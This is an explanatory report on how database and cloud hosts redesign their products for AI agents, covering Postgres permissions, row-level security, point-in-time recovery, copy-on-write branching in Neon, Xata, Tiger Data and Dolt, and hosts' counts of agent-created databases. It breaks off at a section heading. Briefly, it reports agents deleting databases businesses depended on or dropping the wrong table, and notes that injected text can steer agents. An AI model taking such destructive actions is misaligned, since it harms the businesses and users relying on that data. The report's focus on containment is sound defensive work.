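# How database and cloud providers are redesigning their products for AI agents

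## How a hosted database is created, copied and protected

A database host is a company that runs databases on its own servers and rents them out. The typical customer used to be a programmer who created a database by hand on a web page and looked after it for as long as the project lasted. On some platforms, AI agents now create most of the new databases, by the hosts' own counts. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it run commands or call a host's programming interface (API), for example. Agents have also deleted databases that businesses depended on. Hosts have responded with cheap copies of databases, databases meant to last for one task, deletions that a customer can reverse, and credentials that give access to less. These are all forms of containment, which limits what an agent's actions can affect, whatever the agent intends. They raise the question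 of whether such limits belong in the agent or in the systems it acts on.

Many of these hosts offer PostgreSQL, or Postgres, a free database program that keeps data in tables of rows and columns. Other programs work with the tables by sending statements in a language called SQL. SELECT reads rows, UPDATE changes them, DELETE removes them, and DROP TABLE removes the table and everything in it. The host installs Postgres, supplies the disks and processors, and takes the backups. The customer gets a dashboard, which is a web page for settings, and a connection string, which is a line of text with the server's address, a user name and usually a password. Supabase, one such host, backs up its Postgres databases daily and bundles them with a login service and file storage.

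### Two ways to act on a database

Different software handles creating a database and querying it. AWS's guide *Control planes and data planes* defines a control plane as the administrative APIs that create, describe, update, delete and list resources. In a hosted database, the control plane handles what a customer does to the database as a whole, such as creating it, enlarging its disk, pausing it or deleting it. The data plane performs the service's main function, which for a database is answering queries. The terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets the rules by which they move.

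Supabase's *Management API* is a control plane of this kind. Another host, Prisma, shows new customers how to write a script that creates a project with a database inside it and prints the connection details. The customer visits the dashboard only once, to create a token (a long secret string that the script sends with each request).

The distinction matters because rules inside a database don't apply to the control plane. DROP TABLE is a query, and Postgres checks whether the sender may run it. But a call to delete the whole project goes to the host's API, and Postgres doesn't check it. A control-plane token can also give access to the inside of a database, because Supabase's control plane includes an endpoint that runs SQL. Conversely, according to Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens*, the limits a customer puts on a token don't apply to a command that connects with the database password.

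### The older protections

Postgres checks each statement against the permissions of the role that sent it, a role being roughly a named account. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, the role that creates a table normally owns it, and at first only the owner or a superuser (an administrator role) can do anything with it. Other roles need a grant for each kind of action, such as SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or TRUNCATE, which empties a table. The right to drop a table comes with ownership and can't be granted or revoked separately, according to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the same manual chapter. A role has that right if it owns the table or belongs to the role that does. A careful team therefore has one role own the tables and connects the application through another that holds only grants. If a team in a hurry connects the application as the owner instead, the application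 can drop the tables.

Grants apply to tables and columns, while row-level security (RLS) determines which rows each role may see or change. An RLS policy on a table is an expression that must be true for a row to be accessible. Postgres evaluates it for every row before applying the query's own conditions. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* gives the example of a table of user accounts in which ordinary users may change only the row with their own name. If Alice, an ordinary user, sends an UPDATE that sets a new password without specifying a user, Postgres changes only her row and raises no error. On an unprotected table, the same UPDATE would overwrite every user's password.

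That is close to ideal for a careless client, but RLS has gaps. Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute bypass it, as do table owners unless they choose to be subject to it. TRUNCATE ignores it, because policies cover operations on rows and TRUNCATE acts on the whole table. Policies can also surprise the people who write them. A table with RLS enabled and no policy shows no rows, which is the safe way to fail. But when two ordinary policies apply to the same query, Postgres lets a row through if either allows it, so an extra policy widens access unless it is marked as restrictive.

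Roles and policies can't undo the damage done by a permitted statement, but point-in-time recovery can. Postgres keeps a write-ahead log (WAL), an ordered record of every change to the data files, mainly so that the server can recover from a crash. Crunchy Data's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes how an operator can also restore a full copy of the files and replay the log on top, stopping before the end if necessary. If the copy dates from midnight and somebody drops a table at 14:05, the operator can restore the midnight files and replay the log up to 14:04, when the table was still intact.

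Point-in-time recovery restores only an entire cluster, meaning all the databases that one Postgres server manages, according to PostgreSQL's documentation. Going back to 14:04 also loses every order that customers have placed since, unless the operator restores onto a second server and copies the missing table across. The documentation for Pigsty, a packaged version of Postgres, compares this method with replicas, which repeat each change on another machine. A replica takes over when hardware fails, but it can't replace point-in-time recovery because it repeats a dropped table as well. A replica that runs some hours behind helps only if somebody notices the mistake within those hours. Point-in-time recovery can undo the drop, but it can survive the loss of a whole site only if the backups were stored somewhere that the failure did not reach.

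The remaining protections are closer to habits. One is to keep a development database, where teams try things out, separate from the production database that serves their customers. Supabase's tokens now have separate permissions for development and production branches (a branch is a writable copy of a database), and merging a branch requires the production permission. Another is to show a confirmation screen before a click takes effect. Supabase (2026) added one in August for new tokens with limited access. Before the host creates the token, a review step shows the access the customer is about to grant and an overall risk level.

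Some of these protections depend on a person being present. A program that calls the API bypasses the dashboard's confirmation screen. Keeping development separate from production depends on somebody knowing which connection string belongs to which. Backups run automatically, but somebody has to notice the loss, choose the right point to restore to and start the restore. Supabase's API also has a restore endpoint, so a program with the right token can restore a database to an earlier state and lose recent data by doing so. Roles and RLS need nobody present, because Postgres checks every statement, but somebody has to set them up beforehand. Supabase advertises RLS to people who build agents because "agents make autonomous decisions with no human in the loop". The advice is sound as long as the agent connects under a role that the policies apply to, and they normally don't apply to the table's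 owner.

### How a coding agent reaches a database

A coding agent is an agent whose tools let it edit files and run commands, usually on a programmer's own machine. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which a person states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools repeatedly. The software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls, returns the results, and can stop to ask a person for approval.

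Such an agent can reach a database in several ways. The simplest is through the connection string, which is often stored in a settings file in the project's folder. The agent can use it to open a session and send SQL, limited only by the permissions of the role named in the string. The agent can also use the host's command-line program. When a programmer logs in to Supabase's command-line program through the browser, the login creates a token with the same access as the programmer's account, and an agent working in the same terminal can run the same commands. The agent can also use a token to call the control plane directly. A full-access token covers every project its owner can reach, including projects created after the token.

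The newest route is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a service offers tools to an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A service runs an MCP server, which lists its tools and describes each one. The harness shows the list to the model, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the server carries out the call. The current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled" because the model chooses which ones to call, and it recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

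Supabase's MCP server has tools to run SQL, create or pause a project, and merge a branch, but none to delete a project. An agent that has only the MCP server therefore can't delete one. An agent that also has a command line and can read the token could do so through the Management API, which has an endpoint for deleting projects, because Supabase's tokens work for the API, the command-line program and the MCP server.

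The host cannot tell from a token who is using it. API tokens of this sort are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as tokens that anyone who holds them can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The server checks that the token is valid and serves the request. A programmer, a nightly script and an agent can all send the same token, and Supabase counts their requests against one shared rate limit because it tracks these tokens by user.

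The provider does receive some information about the sender. An application that gets its token through OAuth, the standard way for a user to approve an outside program, has its own identity, and Supabase counts its requests separately. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) calls for client programs to identify themselves on each request, but the client writes this label itself, so it could be false. Even a truthful label doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the action, because it only identifies the program.

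### Where a request to drop a table can stop

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "drop this table", and the agent picks the wrong one. The model, its instructions or its harness can stop the mistake. These make up the agent layer, which belongs to whoever builds and runs the agent. If they fail, the token check or the database role can still block the command, and if those fail too, the table can be restored from a backup. These last three safeguards belong to the infrastructure layer, which the agent acts on but does not run.

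Training may have made the model likely to double-check or ask. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a trained rule of the form "never do X" holds only with some probability, which varies with the input and the context. A guard that refuses correctly 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to find and exploit. Their concern is attackers, but over enough sessions an honest mistake will also get through.

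The programmer may have written an instruction, such as a line in the project's notes, that forbids changes to production. It reaches the model as text, alongside error messages, documentation and web pages, and the model cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from ones that an outsider has planted in that material. The instruction makes a forbidden change less likely but cannot block it.

The harness is ordinary code and can hold a tool call until a person approves, but it needs a way to identify which calls to hold. MCP lets a server label each tool with hints, including whether the tool only reads and whether its changes are destructive. A tool without labels is treated as able to write and possibly destructive. A client might then run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before a destructive one. In a March blog post on these hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026)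 maintainers say that a server can mislabel its tools, that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults, and that hints "aren't enforcement". The hints also describe the tool rather than each call, so a database tool that runs SQL carries the same label whether the SQL reads a row or drops a table.

Approval also requires a person to give it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires applications to get the user's consent before invoking any tool, but its documentation acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. According to the March post, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and rely instead on sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment).

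The request reaches the host after it passes the harness. If it comes through the API or the MCP server, the host checks whether the token covers this project and this kind of action. A scoped token, which is valid only for named projects and actions, can fail this check, and Supabase then returns an error. A full-access token passes. If the agent used the connection string, the host skips this check.

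Then Postgres checks the role. PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE* specifies that only the table's owner, the owner of its schema (the named group of tables it belongs to) or a superuser can drop a table. Any other role gets an error. Postgres applies this rule the same way every time, which makes it more reliable than the model's judgement, provided that somebody gave the agent the right role. Even then, an agent that cannot drop the table but holds the DELETE privilege can still remove its rows, which is nearly as bad for the business. RLS would limit the DELETE to the rows that the policy permits.

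After that only recovery is left, with the costs already described: somebody must notice, and the whole cluster goes back together.

A request to delete an entire database is a control-plane call. No statement reaches Postgres, so the database role's permissions don't apply. Once the harness sends the request, only the token check can stop it. If the database is deleted, recovery depends on whether the host keeps its backups.

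## How database branching works, and why it was first built for developers

Some database hosts now offer named copies of a production database, called branches. A programmer can drop the wrong table in a branch without harming the production database. A branch shares unchanged data with the original, so it can take seconds to make and very little space to store. Agents now use branches heavily, but the hosts built them for human programmers, who had trouble getting realistic data to test on.

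### The shared staging database

Programmers had already solved the equivalent problem for code with Git, a program that records every version of a project's files. Each programmer can start a branch, change files there without affecting anyone else, and merge the branch into the main version when the work is ready. Databases had nothing comparable. *Lakebase* (Dange, Dragus and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers give each new feature its own branch of the code, but all those branches still share one database. This is usually a staging database, a stand-in for production that the team uses for tests. If one programmer renames a column in it, everyone else's tests can break.

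The obvious remedy is to give each programmer a full copy of the database. Postgres can export a database to a file and load it elsewhere, or create a new database using an existing one as the template. But these copies share no data, as *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) points out, so ten copies take ten times the space. Hosts that offered cloning mostly restored a snapshot or copied every byte, and Blocks and Files' *Simplyblock provides Postgres Git-style branching* describes both methods as slow and expensive. In October 2025, creating a copy at the host Tiger Data, which calls it a fork, typically took 5 to 20 minutes or more for paying customers, and they paid to store the whole copy. A copy also goes out of date as the original changes.

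In a podcast from Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, the speakers recall making do by filing tickets with a separate database group and testing against mock data, which they call developing against fiction. Mock data may not reproduce the odd values and missing fields of real records, so a change can pass every test and then fail in production. One of the speakers works for Databricks, which sells branching, but the complaint is common among programmers.

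Dolt, an early attempt at a fix, is a SQL database with Git's operations, including branch and merge, according to DoltHub's *The Dolt Commit Graph and Structural Sharing* (2020). Its makers wanted people to be able to return to any earlier state, query the data's full history, and compare and combine versions. Neon, a Postgres host, opened to a wider audience in June 2022, when TechTarget's *Neon previews serverless PostgreSQL database service* described it as a database for developers. Neon released branching that December, according to its *Roadmap*. Smashing Magazine's tutorial *Getting Started With Neon Branching* (2023) walks the reader through a change to a website's contact form and says that anyone who knows Git will "feel right at home".

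Database branching was first built for developers, and vendors added agents to their sales material later. By October 2025, Tiger Data was calling agents "the new developers". Dange and colleagues, who work for Databricks, which has since bought Neon, acknowledge that branching and its underlying architecture existed before the demand from agents.

### Neon: a mark in the log

Neon, Xata, Tiger Data and Dolt all use copy-on-write, a storage method that copies a piece of data only when someone changes it. They differ in what counts as a piece and which part of the system copies it.

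In an ordinary Postgres installation, the data files are the database, and the write-ahead log only helps to repair or restore them. Neon treats the log as the permanent record and reconstructs the contents of the data files from it, which is possible because the log is so detailed. Postgres divides its files into 8 KB pages, and *WAL + S3* (Soto, 2026) shows that each log record of a changed row identifies the exact page affected. Each record also has a log sequence number (LSN), which gives its position in the log. A page and an LSN together therefore identify one version of that page, which a server with the log can rebuild.

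According to Neon's *Top level overview*, Postgres runs on a single machine called the compute node, which keeps no permanent data. When a transaction changes data, the compute node sends the log records to several storage servers called safekeepers, and the change counts as committed once a quorum has acknowledged it. Another server, the pageserver, reads the log and files its records by page and by log sequence number (LSN). From time to time it also saves a complete image of a page so it doesn't have to replay the page's whole history at each request.

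To read a page, Postgres checks its own memory and then a local disk. If the page is in neither, Postgres requests the version at a given LSN from the pageserver. The pageserver finds the latest complete image of the page from before that LSN, applies the changes recorded since then up to that LSN, and returns the result.

Creating a branch takes almost no work because the system copies no pages. It writes one small file that records the new timeline, its parent, and the log sequence number (LSN) at which the two separate. From then on, the branch has its own log, and the parent continues with the old one.

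Suppose the parent's log holds changes to a page at positions 120, 140 and 180, and somebody creates a branch at position 150. When the branch first needs the page, the pageserver finds nothing about it in the branch's log, so it searches the parent's. It takes the latest image of the page from before 150, say one made at 100, and applies the changes from 120 and 140. It leaves out the change at 180, which was made after the branch was created. If the branch later changes the page, that record goes into the branch's log and doesn't affect the parent. Any transaction unfinished at position 150 is missing from the branch, just as it would be after a crash.

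The same mechanism makes recovery faster. To undo the table drop at 14:05 in the earlier example, an operator on Neon can point the database at its state at 14:04 instead of restoring the midnight copy. Soto says that this takes no longer for a huge database than for an empty one. The operator can also create a branch at 14:04 and copy the lost table out of it, which keeps the orders that customers have placed since. Both methods work only as far back as the customer has chosen to keep history.

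Reads become slower as chains of branches get deeper, because the pageserver may have to search a branch's parent, grandparent and so on in turn to find a page. Dange and colleagues recommend detaching a branch once it becomes a production database. Detaching is immediate, and the pageserver copies the ancestors' data across in the background.

### Xata and Tiger Data: copying blocks beneath Postgres

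Neon had to replace the component of Postgres that reads and writes pages. Tiger Data considered a similar design and decided against it. *Fluid Storage* (Freedman and Gichohi, 2025) argues that a host with a modified Postgres must reconcile its changes with every new release and rebuild or recheck each feature that depends on storage. Tiger Data also wanted storage that would work under other database programs. According to Neon's documentation, the part of Postgres that plans and runs queries is unchanged. *Neon* (Vanlightly, 2023), an analysis of the architecture, concluded that Neon was about as close to plain Postgres as a system with shared, separate storage could get. Customers send ordinary SQL under either company's design, so most of the extra work falls on the host's engineers.

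Xata and Tiger Data run unmodified Postgres on a virtual disk. Postgres and the operating system use it like a normal disk, but the host divides it into blocks and stores them across many machines. An index records where each block is.

Xata creates a branch by making a second index that points to the same blocks as the parent's index. It then starts a new, unmodified Postgres server on the virtual disk that the new index describes. At first, the parent and the branch share every block. When either writes to a shared block, the storage system copies that block first, and afterwards each index points to its own version. Suppose a database occupies eight blocks, and the parent or the branch has changed blocks 3 and 6. The system then stores ten blocks, while two full copies would need sixteen.

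Tiger Data gets the same result with version numbers, which it calls generations. If a customer forks a parent disk at generation 5, parent and child each start their own generation 6 for new writes, and the child records that it came from the parent's generation 5. To read a block, the system searches backwards from the newest generation until it finds the block. An unchanged block is in one of generations 0 to 5, which parent and child share. The records of which blocks belong to which generation add only about 0.003% to the storage, so the system can keep them in memory.

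Tiger Data at first offered copy-on-write forks only on its free plan, where they took about 30 to 90 seconds, according to its October 2025 documentation. For paying customers, it created forks by restoring a backup and then replaying the log, which took 5 to 20 minutes or more.

Postgres 18 can do something similar on a single machine if the file system supports copy-on-write. But Ang and colleagues note that the operator must disconnect everyone from the source database during cloning. That is much more acceptable for a test database at night than for the database of a shop that is taking orders.

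Xata's documentation warns that a branch contains any sensitive data that its parent does, a warning that applies to every design here. A branch limits the damage that a programmer or an agent can do to the original, but they can still read the sensitive data. Xata suggests that developers branch from an anonymised copy of production.

### Dolt: a pointer to a tree

Dolt's makers wrote a new storage engine. Most databases, including Postgres, find rows quickly with a B-tree, which keeps them in order of their key (a customer number, for example). The bottom level of the tree holds the rows, and each level above it narrows the search to a smaller range of keys. The tree's shape depends on the order in which the rows were added. Two tables with identical rows can therefore be stored differently on disk, and a program comparing them has to read both in full.

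Dolt uses a variant called a prolly tree, short for probabilistic B-tree, whose shape depends only on its contents. Each node's address comes from a hash function, which turns the node's content into a short code and always gives the same code for the same content. A higher node contains the addresses of the nodes below it, so its address changes whenever anything beneath it changes. DoltHub's *Storage Engine* describes how the rows determine the address of the table, and the tables together determine one address for the whole database, called the root.

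In Dolt, a branch is a name that points to the root of a tree of nodes, and creating one adds only the pointer (DoltHub, *How Dolt Scales to Millions of Versions, Branches, and Rows*, 2025). When someone changes a row on the branch, Dolt writes new versions of the node that holds the row and every node above it, up to the root. The branch then points to the new root. The old and new versions of the tree share all the other nodes.

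The addresses also make comparison fast. Dolt starts by comparing the addresses of the two roots. If they match, the databases are identical. If they differ, Dolt compares the nodes one level down, skips every pair with the same address and follows only the ones that differ. If twenty rows have changed in a table of ten million, it goes almost directly to those twenty. The amount of work grows with the number of differences, whereas with B-trees it grows with the size of the table.

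Dolt merges two branches with a three-way merge, which compares each branch with the version they both started from. If only one branch changed a row, the merged table takes that change. If both changed the same value in different ways, the changes conflict and somebody has to choose between them.

DoltHub, the company behind Dolt, calls Dolt the only SQL database with branches, which is true only if a branch must be able to merge. Customers must adopt a different database engine to use it, though DoltHub makes a version for Postgres users called DoltgreSQL. Ang and colleagues also found that Dolt's reads slow down as branches and changes accumulate.

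### What fifty branches cost to store

Suppose a company has a 100 GB production database, stored in 8 KB pages. Fifty programmers each want a copy, and each changes 1,000 pages while testing.

| Method | Calculation | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 50 × 100 GB | 5 TB |
| Copy-on-write, 8 KB pages | 50 × 1,000 × 8 KB | 400 MB |
| Copy-on-write, 64 KB blocks, worst case | 50 × 1,000 × 64 KB | 3.2 GB |

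The database has about 12.5 million pages, and each programmer changes fewer than one in ten thousand of them. Giving each programmer a full copy duplicates the unchanged pages fifty times.

The last row differs because storage systems beneath Postgres copy data in their own blocks rather than in Postgres pages. Ang and colleagues give a range of 4 to 64 KB for these blocks. A 64 KB block holds eight pages, and a change to any one of them makes the system copy all eight. If the 1,000 changed pages each lie in a different block, the branch needs eight times the space it would with page-level copying. If they lie side by side, they fill 125 blocks, or 8 MB per branch and 400 MB in all, the same as with page-level copying. Real changes fall between these two cases. Even the worst case takes less than a thousandth of the space of full copies, so saving space is a poor reason to choose a host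 by its block size. Block size has more effect on speed, because a small update can cause a much larger write.

Writes to the parent also use storage, which the example leaves out. With block copying, when production overwrites a shared block, the system must keep the old version for as long as any branch points to it. If production rewrites 5 GB of blocks in the week after all fifty branches were created, the system keeps 5 GB of old blocks for them, far more than the branches' own changes take up. A branch is therefore nearly free to create, but a forgotten one gets more expensive as production changes. Neon keeps old log records instead, which the pageserver can't discard while a branch still depends on them. It also keeps history so that customers can restore to an earlier point. Dange and colleagues report that page storage across their service is about seven times the size of the live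 data, and that retained history is usually the largest part of it.

### Why a transaction can't do the same job

SQL databases have long let programs try changes and undo them. A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. Until the program commits the transaction, other users don't see its changes, and the program can roll them all back. The program can also set a savepoint inside a transaction and later undo only the changes made after it.

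This looks a lot like branching, but an example from Ang and colleagues shows where it falls short. An agent is adding loyalty tiers to a shop's database. It creates a branch, B1, and adds a column for the tier. It then creates B2 from B1 and assigns each customer a tier there based on past payments. Tests show that nearly everyone is in the lowest tier, so the agent creates B3 from B1 and assigns the tiers again with better thresholds. This time the tests pass, and the agent merges B3 and deletes the other branches.

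A program could do much of this with savepoints. It would add the column, set a savepoint, assign the tiers, run the tests, roll back and try again. But a transaction has a single line of history, and each rollback erases the previous attempt, so the program can only try one version at a time, and two people can't test B2 and B3 side by side. The attempts also have no lasting names that a colleague could use to connect to them the next day, and if the connection drops, all uncommitted work is lost.

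Long transactions also cause problems for other users of the database. When Postgres updates a row, it keeps the old version for any transaction that may still need to see it, and a cleanup process removes it later. A transaction that stays open for two days delays that cleanup, so old row versions pile up in production. A programmer who wants to compare two ways of indexing the same table also needs to keep both versions at once, but a transaction can only apply one and then undo it.

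A transaction still has the least overhead for a quick series of attempts made one after another. Ang and colleagues found transactions fast on the few tasks that never needed two versions at once.

### Suspending idle branches

Copy-on-write saves disk space, but a branch of a Postgres database also needs a running Postgres server with memory and processors. Neon and Xata give every branch its own server, so fifty branches could share nearly all their storage and still cost as much to run as fifty separate databases.

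Neon shuts down the compute node of a database that nobody is using. This doesn't put the data at risk, because Neon stores it separately and the compute node holds nothing permanent. A periodic job checks when each database last received a query and, by default, shuts down its compute node after five minutes without one. When a program next connects, Neon holds the connection open, assigns a virtual machine from a pool that is already running and starts Postgres on it. The median wait is under half a second. Dange and colleagues report that without the pool the wait could be several minutes, because cloud providers are sometimes slow to supply a new machine.

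If each of fifty branches is used for one unbroken hour a day but runs around the clock, the customer pays for 1,200 hours of compute daily. Pausing each branch after five idle minutes reduces that to about 54 hours. Xata lets customers set the idle delay from 15 minutes to 3 hours and doesn't charge for compute while a branch is paused.

Dolt creates a branch without starting another server, which is one reason its branches appear so quickly, but a heavy query on one branch can slow down the others. Giving each branch its own compute node reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a Neon branch and its parent use the same pageservers.

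### What can return from a branch

Most database branches can't be merged, unlike Git branches, which are usually created for that purpose. Dange and colleagues state that Lakebase, which runs the same database as Neon, doesn't support merging because there is no well-defined way to reconcile physical data that has diverged, and because the application often has to resolve the conflicts.

Merging is difficult because these systems copy data by the page, and an 8 KB page usually holds many rows. If a programmer changes one row on the branch and a customer changes another row of the same page in production, the storage system has two versions of the page, each missing the other's change. To combine them, it would have to identify the individual rows. Dolt can do this because its tree is arranged by the key of each row. Even then, some conflicts need a decision that no storage engine can make,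 such as which order should keep the number 5001 if the branch and production have each used it for a different customer.

Ang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which products support merging. Its table of features lists Dolt, Tiger Data and Xata as fully supporting it, but according to the accompanying text, only Dolt has built-in merging and comparison. The hosts' own documentation supports the text. Xata says that users cannot merge branches. Tiger Data tells customers they can merge a fork back, but its documentation gives commands only for creating, listing and deleting forks. Tiger Data has also written of schema changes "merged into production once finalized", which probably means that developers run the same change again on the production database.

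Xata recommends that a developer write a migration, a script that changes the structure of the tables, and try it on a branch. If it works, the developer or an automated process runs the same script on production. This suits human teams well, because the script is already in Git with the rest of the code and nobody needs to keep the test data on the branch. It helps less when someone has spent a week correcting customers' addresses on a branch, because those corrections won't reach production unless they are also written as a script.

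Another way is to make the branch the new production database, which Freedman and Gichohi suggest for the best of several experiments. This avoids merging, but the branch lacks any changes customers have made to the old database since the branch was created. The method is safe for a prototype without users, whereas a shop would have to stop taking orders first or copy the missing orders to the branch.

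Comparing branches is somewhat easier. Dolt can list the rows that differ between two branches. Neon has no such command, but Soto points out that a developer can query the database as it was before a migration and as it is now. The developer has to write those queries and know which tables to check, so the queries will show whether an expected change took place but may well miss an unexpected one. Ang and colleagues found no system that could run a single query across many branches, for example to find which of a hundred attempts gave the best result.

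A branch therefore protects production only while the work is going on. Afterward, a person or agent still has to run the migration on the production database, using a role that can alter its tables. If the script names the wrong table to drop and the test on the branch didn't expose the mistake, it will drop that table in production.

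## AI agents become the main creators of databases, 2024 to 2026

When Neon opened for general use in 2024, people created most of its databases. About a year later, people created fewer than one in five. Supabase reported a similar change in 2026. Both companies did their own counts and benefit from being known as the place where agents build, so the figures need some checking.

### The hosts' own counts

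In May 2025 Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, agreed to buy the database company Neon for $1 billion, according to CRN's *Databricks $1B Neon Buy To Build World’s ‘Best Postgres’ Tech, CEOs Explain*. Ghodsi, Tavakoli-Shiraji and colleagues, in *Databricks + Neon*, reported that agents had created 30% of Neon's databases when the service opened and that the share had since passed 80%. They don't specify whether the 80% figure covers all of Neon's databases or only new ones. Neon's chief executive, Nikita Shamgunov, wrote that over 80% "were being created" by agents, which suggests new ones. If so, and if people kept creating databases at the same rate, the number created by agents in a given period must have grown about ninefold.

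Neon was growing fast before that. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Neon's total at 20,000 databases in early 2023 and over 700,000 by April 2024.

Supabase says its customers created more databases in 2025 than in all earlier years combined. In June 2026 Supabase (2026) announced that agents were deploying the majority of databases on its platform and that the number of databases had risen 600% in a year. Its chief executive, Paul Copplestone, named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the largest contributor since January. The French trade site LeMagIT put the agents' share at 60% in *DBaaS : Supabase s’imagine en « back-end à la demande » pour l’IA agentique*. On 4 August Copplestone posted that Supabase was creating over a million Postgres databases a week, not counting read replicas (copies that only answer queries), which is more than 140,000 a day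 according to Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week*.

Later figures for the agents' share differ. Estimates from the autumn of 2026 in Sacra's *Supabase* put coding agents' share at roughly 70% of 4 to 5 million new databases a month. Knight (2026) gives about 60% in December in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, which is based on an interview with two Supabase managers. The share may have fallen, but it seems more likely that the two figures measure different things.

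### What counts as an agent

Databricks described the Neon figure in two ways. PYMNTS's *Databricks Boosts AI Agent Business With $1 Billion Neon Purchase* reports that the company's news release, citing in-house telemetry, attributed more than 80% of databases to AI agents. But its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told the press that four in five were "spun up by code, not humans".

Code is a much wider category than agents. It includes a script that creates a test database every night, and the ordinary server program of a website builder that creates a database whenever a customer clicks "new app". Neither involves a model deciding that it needs a database. The token looks the same to the host in each case. Neon knows which customer's account each call came from, so it could have counted every database from an app-building company as the work of an agent. Ghodsi and colleagues give the percentages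 without a definition.

Supabase's 60% figure has the same problem. Supabase attributes its majority to agents, Arkolith reports the June figure as databases launched by "some kind of AI tool", and the French technology site Clubic describes them as created with the help of AI. A database that a programmer creates by running a script from a chatbot fits Clubic's description but not Supabase's. Copplestone conceded in August that exact attribution to AI is hard to define. In the same reply, he claimed that databases launched or developed by hand were "converging on zero", which is hard to reconcile with a December figure that leaves 40% to something other than agents.

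The 40% of new databases not created by agents is also odd because it is so large. Asplund, in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY*, takes the 600% rise to mean database launches, so for every 100 new databases in mid-2026 there were about 14 a year earlier. If agents created 60 of the 100, the other 40 are still nearly three times the previous year's total. People could have created some of those 40, since Supabase's registered users more than doubled in seven months. But programs probably created some too, so the 60% figure depends on whether those programs count as agents.

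App builders are the most likely source of the confusion. On these services, a person describes an app in ordinary language and an agent writes it. One of them, Replit, uses Neon, which wrote in April 2025 that Replit's agent was creating thousands of databases a day and that agents overall were creating one every few seconds. One every five seconds would be about 17,000 a day, so Replit alone may have accounted for a large part of Neon's figure. Two others, Lovable and Bolt, resell Supabase under their own names. According to a daily.dev summary of Supabase's service for such platforms, they have created millions of projects with it.

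One app can also add several databases to the count. Draftbit, a mobile app builder, creates separate Supabase projects for each new app's development, staging and production environments, so each app adds three databases.

App builders were probably the main source in 2025, but Asplund thinks coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now drive more of Supabase's growth. This agrees with Copplestone's remark about Claude Code, though neither gives a breakdown between app builders and coding agents. The direction of the trend is fairly certain, but the exact percentages are much less reliable. Two hosts report the trend, and Sacra describes something similar at Vercel, a website host where agents initiated more than half of deployments by June 2026.

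### How many last, and what they hold

A count of new databases includes production systems, prototypes, test copies and databases that agents created and then abandoned. Arkolith lists the figures that would distinguish them, such as how many databases are still active after 7 or 30 days.

Sacra estimates that the number of databases Supabase manages rose from about 8 million to 50 million in a year, a gain of 42 million. Even at 5 million a month, the top of the current range, Supabase would have created only 60 million databases that year. If these estimates are right, at least 70% of the new databases still existed at the end of the year. They weren't necessarily in use, because an abandoned database stays in the total until somebody deletes it. Harold Giménez, Supabase's vice president of product and technology, told Knight's interviewers that agents launch quick, disposable workloads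 and may abandon them.

Payment is another weak indicator of use. About 2.5% of Supabase's registered users were paying customers in mid-2026, according to Asplund. This understates use, because a platform such as Lovable pays Supabase on behalf of everyone who builds apps on it. Supabase's founders claim, according to Sacra, that nearly every sign-up through an agent ends in a working backend (the database and login service behind an app), and that more of these users go on to pay. But a working backend may be idle within a month, and Sacra lists prototypes that never become lasting applications among Supabase's risks.

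The share of databases that agents create is almost no guide to the share of data those databases hold. For example, a shop might keep its orders in one 100 GB database that a programmer created in 2021, while its agents have since made 400 test databases of 10 MB each. Agents would then have created 99.8% of the shop's databases, but those would hold less than 4% of its data, and losing them all would not affect customers.

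Agents also make databases that people put to real use. Researchers at UpGuard, a security company, found about 300,000 web domains linked to Supabase and tried to read a table called "users" on each without logging in. They could read tables in 16,326 databases, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, and more than half of these contained personal data. One belonged to an Indian site for paid content and held records of 65,467 users, including passport and driving licence numbers.

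UpGuard blamed coding agents whose users didn't know how their databases were configured. Many of the databases had row-level security (RLS) turned off. Supabase had begun to turn it on by default for tables made in its graphical editor, but not for tables made through the API, which agents use. In other cases, developers had turned RLS on but written the rules badly. The study covered only public websites and can't show what fraction of agent-made databases matter to anyone, but it found that some hold data whose exposure harms people.

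### The life of a short-lived database

An ephemeral database is created for a single task and deleted soon afterwards. In *The Invisible Database*, Soto describes agents that create and discard databases for each app, session or line of exploration, at unpredictable times.

Suppose a member of a tennis club asks an app builder for a page where people can book courts. The builder's agent decides that the app needs a database for bookings, and the builder's software requests one from the host's control plane using the builder's own token. If the host is Neon, it returns a connection string in about a second. The agent puts the string in the app's settings, creates tables for courts and bookings, adds a few invented rows and tests the page. It may copy the database before a risky change so it can go back.

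Ten minutes later the member closes the browser. Neon soon suspends the idle compute node but keeps the tables in storage. If the member comes back on Saturday, the first query restarts the node, and the bookings are still there.

If the member never comes back, somebody has to delete the database, which is easy to overlook. The builder's software can send a delete call when a project closes or after a fixed number of days. The agent could also send it, but its task is over by then and nothing prompts it to. In 2024, Neon warned companies that run agents that they would quickly accumulate many inactive databases, because some are used for only a few minutes. Many "ephemeral" databases therefore continue to exist after people stop using them.

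### Databases for people without an account

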